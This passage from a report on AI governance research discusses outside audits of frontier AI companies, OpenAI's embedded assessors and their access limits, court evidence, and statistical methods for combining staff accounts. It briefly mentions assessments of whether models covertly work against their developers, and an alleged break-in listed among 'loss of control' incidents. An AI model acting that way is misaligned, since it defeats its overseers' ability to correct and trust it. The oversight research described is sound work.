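Outside checks like this still depend on what a company agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms that would give auditors access to staff interviews, governance records, training processes, model internals, and data on how a company allocates its computing power. The depth of access would depend on the audit's scope and on how much confidence it is meant to provide.

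Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and say that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

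To check the claim about testing time, a level 2 auditor could interview the tester and ask for the test plan and logs. To protect secrets, the company could show some records to only part of the audit team, on its premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could correct factual errors in the draft report, but not dictate the conclusions. Its board would receive the unredacted report even if the public saw only a summary.

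Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would gain work from the proposal. The authors recognise the conflict of interest in auditing, and recommend disclosing financial ties and looking for ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies that pay them.

Starting in 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

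### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Thezvi quotes much of the announcement.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on what outsiders will learn |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves in advance the staff it can talk to |
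| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | The assessment covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

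According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its four assessors will get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they could learn only incidentally how much time testers had.

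The limits on assessors' conversations with employees matter most for checking accounts. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

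Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In a study of testing time, this could keep researchers from finding the contradictions they need. For example, OpenAI might approve interviews with the head of safety and the product manager, who both attended the launch meeting, but not with the engineer who kept the computer schedule.

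Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

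### The attestation term

Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Assessors have good reason to require more than an employee's word. If they published every worrying remark from office conversations, they would spread some false ones, and a company that feared this would let fewer staff talk. When a company confirms a remark, it also makes an official statement that later records could contradict. Corroboration may protect the employee too, because a published finding can rest on a log or a company statement instead of on what she said in conversation.

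But the company confirming the information has a stake in it. Suppose employees tell an assessor 20 true things, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable. The company confirms all ten favourable statements and two of the unfavourable ones. The assessor independently proves three of the other eight and publishes 15 findings. All of them are true, but two thirds are favourable, compared with half of what employees said.

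Evidence about fear and pressure would be harder to verify than some other kinds, because it often consists of unrecorded remarks. The assessor could establish from logs that a test lasted five days, but she would find it much harder to prove that a manager told the tester, in a corridor, to stop asking for more time. The company could decline to attest to the remark without lying, because the manager may not remember it.

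The right to disclose a refusal reduces this problem. A statement such as "OpenAI declined to attest to a finding about the length of testing" shows readers where to look, but it could also reveal to managers which of the few approved employees had talked about it. If the assessor makes the statement vaguer to protect that person, readers learn less.

Apollo could help without exposing anyone by reporting how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI gave, refused or left unanswered, and how many findings it proved in other ways. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Its unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people outside management will see what is redacted from the public version.

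thezvi reports that Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but they know how such access works in practice because they worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation.

### Sworn testimony

A court, unlike a researcher or invited assessor, can compel people to answer and companies to hand over documents. Lawyers can then show a witness what she wrote at the time and ask her to explain any difference from her testimony. Witnesses risk prosecution if they knowingly lie under oath, but they can still misremember, and their lawyers prepare them to volunteer as little as possible.

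Musk v. OpenAI, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, put some of this material on the public record. In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo he had written for board members in 2023, which criticised Altman. He said that most of its screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. A reader of the memo might have assumed that its many exhibits came from many sources. The criticisms may still be true, but a researcher would have needed independent evidence for those that relied on Murati's screenshots.

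Documents from the time can also be ambiguous. Musk's lawyers quoted private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017 as evidence of what the founders intended. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had taken passages out of context. Private notes written at the time aren't influenced by hindsight, but they may include plans that the writer was only considering and soon rejected. A researcher should read the entries before and after the quoted one and check what the writer did next.

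Another case could produce evidence more directly about testing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. These are still only allegations. If the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange documents, test logs and internal messages may become public, and researchers could compare them with what staff told interviewers before anyone expected a lawsuit.

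## Combining accounts that disagree and reporting them

Most researchers have to publish without the company logs that a court can order a company to hand over, often after informants have contradicted one another. How to handle a contradiction depends on whether the question has a single true answer.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Suppose a researcher asks five people at the invented company whether the cyberattack tests finished before the March launch. Three say yes and two say no. At least two of them are wrong, and she should try to find out who. If the same five split three to two on whether the tests were good enough, she can report the split itself as the finding.

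If a researcher writes that "staff are divided over whether the tests finished", she presents a factual mistake as a point of view. This helps a company that cut the tests short, because its false account is then reported as one side of a debate. If she writes that "staff consider the tests adequate" when two of them sincerely disagree, she discards their opinions as if they were errors, even though those two may be the only people who ran the tests.

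Probabilities need to be both combined and reported by group. Combining several forecasts makes sense because one can be more accurate than another, but a large gap between groups is also a finding. The geometric mean of the highest and lowest Challenger estimates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, is about 1 in 3,200. Reporting only that figure would have hidden how far apart engineers and managers were.

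Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker (2000), in *Informants in Organizational Marketing Research*, put these decisions in a sensible order. The researcher first decides whether an objective answer exists. If it does and she can get a record of it, she uses that instead of informants. Without a record, she needs at least two informants, unless she expects one to be almost perfectly accurate. If people's jobs could slant their answers, she needs at least one informant from each kind of job.

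### What an average gains

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the things people are rating, such as how rushed each of ten launches was, rather than error. If one informant's ratings have reliability *r*, the average of *k* informants' ratings has reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), according to the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is 0.40, reliability rises to 0.57 with two informants, 0.77 with five and 0.87 with ten, so the second informant adds more than the sixth to tenth combined.

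The formula holds only if each person's errors are independent of everyone else's. Suppose 40 percent of the variation in each person's ratings comes from real differences between launches, 30 percent from gossip that everyone has heard, and 30 percent from the person's own errors. Averaging five people reduces only the last part, from 30 percent to 6, so reliability rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.53. Adding more informants can't raise it above about 0.57.

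The researcher probably wouldn't notice the problem, because she would normally estimate reliability from how closely informants agree. These informants' ratings correlate at 0.70 because they all reflect the same gossip as well as the truth. Putting 0.70 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.92 for five people, but the true figure is 0.53.

Informants at AI companies have also rarely all seen the same launches. If a tester saw the first four, an engineer the last three and a former employee only the first, it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects a rushed launch or a harsh rater. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* (2008) proposes a way to estimate the reliability of ratings when only some informants have rated the same things. In simulations, its estimates were at least as precise as the usual ones.

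### Giving some informants more weight

A simple average gives the engineer who ran a test the same weight as a colleague who skimmed the summary. Van Bruggen and colleagues tested several alternatives to simple averaging on marketing students who ran simulated companies in teams of two to four. They asked 67 students, separately, to recall eight figures, such as the prices and advertising budgets their team had just set. Another 39 forecast their brands' popularity and their next budget. The students rated their certainty in each answer from 1 to 9, and the simulation supplied the true values.

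| How the researchers combined a team's answers | Average error, recalled figures | Average error, forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 16.3% | 26.9% |
| More weight on answers close to the team's average | 14.2% | 25.6% |
| More weight on confident answers | 12.8% | 23.0% |
| More weight on people who were accurate on similar forecasts | Not tested | 19.0% |

The published article, *Informants in organizational marketing research* (2002), likewise reports that weighting by confidence or competence did better than weighting by closeness to the group, which did better than a simple average.

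The working paper also reports a much lower error of 7.9 percent for recalled figures. Van Bruggen and colleagues got it by raising each confidence score to about the 13th power. The answer of a student who rated her certainty at 9 then counted about 185 times as much as that of one who rated his at 6, so the most confident member's answer nearly determined the team's. But the researchers needed the true values to choose that power. An interviewer doesn't have those values, so the 12.8 percent error is a fairer guide to what she could achieve.

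Confidence is likely to be less useful at an AI company than among the students, who all had the same role and could win prizes for accuracy. A vice-president who has read two summaries may rate her certainty at 9 because she is used to defending the company, while the engineer who saw the test crash may say 6 because he knows how much he didn't see.

It is safer to weight people by their accuracy on a few questions the researcher can already answer, such as how long the tests took before an earlier launch. These questions should resemble the ones she needs answered. In the forecasting experiment, weighting students by their accuracy on other forecasts gave an error of 19.0 percent, while weighting them by how well they recalled past figures gave an error of 22.8 percent.

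The researcher could instead bring her informants together and ask them to agree on an answer, but the senior person's view may prevail. Van Bruggen and colleagues cite a study in which Kumar and colleagues asked sales managers and fleet managers at a vehicle rental company to resolve the differences between their answers. The joint answers were closer to those the higher-ranking sales managers had given beforehand.

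### Working out who knows without an answer key

Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate each informant's knowledge from the answers alone, even when the researcher has no known answers to check them against. The method, called cultural consensus theory, relies on people giving the same answer when they know the right one and agreeing only by luck when they guess.

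Suppose two informants each know the answers to 70 percent of a set of true-or-false questions and guess the rest. They both know the answer to 0.70 × 0.70, or 49 percent, of the questions, and always match on those. On the other 51 percent, at least one is guessing, so they match half the time. They should therefore match on 49 + 25.5, or 74.5 percent, of the questions. For questions with *L* possible answers, the expected match rate is *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*, where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the shares of answers that the two people know.

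The researcher can see how often people's answers match but not how much each person knows, so she works backwards from the match rates. Say a tester and an engineer match on 86 percent of true-or-false questions, the tester and a manager on 68 percent, and the engineer and the manager on 66 percent. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives the share of answers one person knows multiplied by the share the other knows, which is 0.72, 0.36 and 0.32 for the three pairs. Only one set of shares gives all three products: the tester knows 90 percent of the answers, the engineer 80 percent and the manager 40 percent.

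She can then weigh their answers on a disputed question. Counting lucky guesses, the tester is right 95 percent of the time, the engineer 90 percent and the manager 70 percent. If the tester says a safeguard was switched off and the other two say it wasn't, the odds that it was are 19 to 21, or nearly even, whereas a simple vote would go two to one against the tester.

Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 general-knowledge questions. The researchers' estimates of how much each student knew correlated at .93 with estimates based on the real answers. The researchers also recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when they used only four students, two of whom knew little. They calculated that nine informants who each know about 70 percent of the answers are enough to settle at least 95 percent of true-or-false questions with 99 percent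 confidence.

With all 41 students' answers, the method got one question wrong, because most of the students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. The method cannot distinguish a widely shared mistake from shared knowledge. It was designed for studying a community's beliefs, such as which diseases its members consider contagious. For events at an AI company, it shows only what staff commonly believe happened.

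The calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard, that people answer independently, and that one set of correct answers applies to everyone. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that differences in difficulty did little harm. Shared rumours and briefings are a bigger problem because they break the independence assumption. The formal model also requires categorical answers, such as yes or no, but *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method, describes an informal version with fewer assumptions.

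### Two sets of answers

The method fails when people don't share one set of answers. Romney and colleagues analysed interviews from a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. The 24 people interviewed largely agreed on which diseases were contagious. But the answers of 23 people about whether each disease needed hot or cold remedies showed no common pattern, and neither did those of a subgroup of 12 whose answers had looked more alike.

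An AI company could instead have two camps. Suppose 12 safety researchers and eight product engineers answer 40 yes-or-no questions about which faults should stop a release. Everyone on a team gives the same answers, but the two teams differ on 20 questions, so members of different teams agree half the time, as often as if they were guessing. An analyst who looks for a single set of correct answers will get the safety team's, because that team is larger, and conclude that the safety researchers know everything and the engineers nothing. With 12 engineers and eight safety researchers, she would conclude the opposite.

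The researcher can check whether everyone shares one set of answers by using factor analysis, which finds the main patterns in how closely people's answers match. If they do, the strongest pattern should be several times stronger than any other. In the general-knowledge test, it was more than five times as strong as the next. With the two teams, it would be only 1.5 times as strong, so the researcher should report what each team believes instead of trying to decide which is right.

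### Measuring agreement about beliefs

Researchers often check how far people agree before averaging their opinions. *Answers to 20 questions about interrater reliability and interrater agreement* (2008) describes this use of agreement measures. A common measure is *r*_wg, which is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' variance to the variance expected if everyone picked a rating at random. If all ratings are equally likely, the random variance is (*A*² − 1)/12, where *A* is the number of points on the scale, so it is 2 for a five-point scale.

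An index of 1 means everyone gave the same rating, and 0 means the ratings were as scattered as random ones. *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* treats values up to 0.30 as a lack of agreement and values above 0.70 as strong agreement.

Suppose four employees rate the statement "The cyberattack tests had enough time" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and answer 2, 2, 5 and 5. The mean is 3.5, which suggests mild agreement, but nobody chose 3 or 4. The variance is 3, so the index is 1 − 3/2, or −0.5. A negative index means that the ratings are further apart than random ratings would typically be, often because the raters belong to opposing groups.

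Separating the ratings by job shows what happened.

| Who answered | Ratings | Mean | *r*_wg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Safety | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 5, 5 | 5 | 1 |

The perfect scores for the two teams mean little, because two people who pick at random from five ratings will match a fifth of the time. The table shows the pattern a researcher should look for in a larger sample. Weighting the two means by team size would not help, because with nine product engineers for every safety researcher, the weighted mean is 4.7 and the safety team's objection almost disappears.

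The index can also make agreement look stronger than it is. Staff who know nothing about a test may avoid 1 and 2 out of loyalty and choose evenly among 3, 4 and 5. The variance of their guesses would then be about 0.67, instead of the usual baseline of 2. Ratings with a variance of 0.6 score 0.70 against the usual baseline but only 0.10 against this more realistic one.

*Context matters*, a study of how to measure workplace climate, gives a version of the index for a set of several questions, using the average variance across them. *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) compares other measures, including the average deviation. In the example, the average deviation is 1.5 points, which is easier for most readers to understand than an index of −0.5.

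The researcher should choose how to divide the staff into groups before she looks at the answers. If she tries eight unrelated divisions, such as seniority, office and year of hiring, and each has a 5 percent chance of showing a gap between groups by luck, she has a 34 percent chance of finding at least one false gap.

### What a report should state

Researchers often leave out basic details of their interviews. In *Elite Interviewing in Political Science*, Tuncel examined 145 articles from 13 leading journals, published between 2000 and 2023, that used interviews with politicians, officials and other elites. About 26 percent left out the number of people interviewed, 71 percent left out how the researchers recruited them, and only 10 percent included the questions.

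Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) propose an "Interview Methods Appendix" that would supply these details. It covers where the names came from, who refused or never replied, whether the interviews reached saturation, and how the researcher conducted and recorded them. They illustrate it with an invented study of how Germany dealt with far-right parties. In that study, the researcher approached 18 people and interviewed ten, but none of the four from the far right and neither of the two constitutional judges. The table's last row still lists saturation for the whole study as high, and only the separate rows show that two of the five groups are missing.

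Bleich and Pekkanen's table has a row for each person interviewed, with the date of the interview and sometimes the name of whoever recommended them. At an AI company, managers could identify interviewees by comparing those dates with staff calendars and following the recommendations from one employee to the next. Bleich and Pekkanen accept that some details have to stay confidential. For AI staff, it is safer to publish totals for each job group.

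Here is what such a report could state about 20 interviews at the invented company.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All current employees, excluding contractors |
| Sampling frame | 400 names from papers, system cards, professional profiles and conference programmes |
| People approached | 60: 18 in capabilities, 15 in safety, 22 in product and 5 in infrastructure |
| Result | 20 interviews, 15 refusals and 25 people who never answered |
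| Terms of access | The company did not approve the interviews or see a draft; participants checked their own quotes |
| Mode | Video calls of 40 to 60 minutes in April, with written notes and no recordings |
| Question | "Did the cyberattack tests before the March release have enough time?" |
| Funder | A foundation that also pays for campaigns for AI regulation |
| Who is missing | Everyone in infrastructure, policy and leadership |

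If the company had arranged the interviews, the entry on access would also need to include who chose the participants and whether the company could remove anything. *Information to include in a qualitative methods section* (Aurini, Heath and Howells, 2016) adds the place of the interview to the list, which matters if it was next to the manager's office. COREQ, a 32-item checklist for interview and focus-group studies in health research, includes the interviewer's training and relationship with the participants.

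Response rates also need a definition, and the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) publishes standard formulas. The strictest counts everyone who might have been eligible, which gives 20 out of 60, or 33 percent. If the researcher estimates that five of the 25 people who never answered had already left the company, another AAPOR formula lets her exclude them, which gives 20 out of 55, or 36 percent. The difference is small here but would be large if she had taken most of the names from old papers.

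### Two sentences about the same 20 interviews

The 20 participants answered the question about testing time as follows.

| Group | Too little time | Enough time | Saw too little to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Capabilities | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 5 |

A bad report would be: "Nearly half of the company's staff say it releases models without proper testing."

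Nine out of 20 is nearly half of the people interviewed, but eight of the 20 work in safety, which has only 5 percent of the company's staff. Weighting the three groups by size would lower the figure to about 28 percent, which would still be a rough estimate that leaves out infrastructure, policy and leadership. The sentence also describes how the company tests all its models, but the answers were only about the time for one kind of test before one release.

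A good report would read: "Of 60 employees invited to confidential interviews in April, 20 took part. Six of the eight in safety, two of the five in capabilities and one of the seven in product said the cyberattack tests before the March release were given too little time. Five of the 20 had seen too little to judge."

That is too long for a headline, but "Six of eight safety staff interviewed say cyberattack tests were too short" would fit and is still accurate.

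### A checklist for readers

Readers can use these ten questions to assess any report about what AI companies' staff do or believe. If the report omits how many people the researcher approached, readers should treat its percentages as describing only the people who answered.

1. Does the claim describe all staff, one team, or only the people who took part?
2. Is it about an event, a usual practice, a belief or a forecast?
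3. Where did the researcher get people's names, and which jobs did that source miss?
4. How many people did the researcher approach, and how many refused or never answered?
5. What could participants lose by answering, and who could link their answers to them?
6. Who paid for the work, arranged access to staff, or could change the text?
7. What exactly did the researcher ask, and would a product engineer and a safety researcher understand it the same way?
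8. How many people held the view, how many rejected it, and how many didn't know or weren't asked?
9. Do the results for each job group tell the same story as the total?
10. If the claim is about an event, how did each informant learn of it, and does a record or someone with opposite interests support it?
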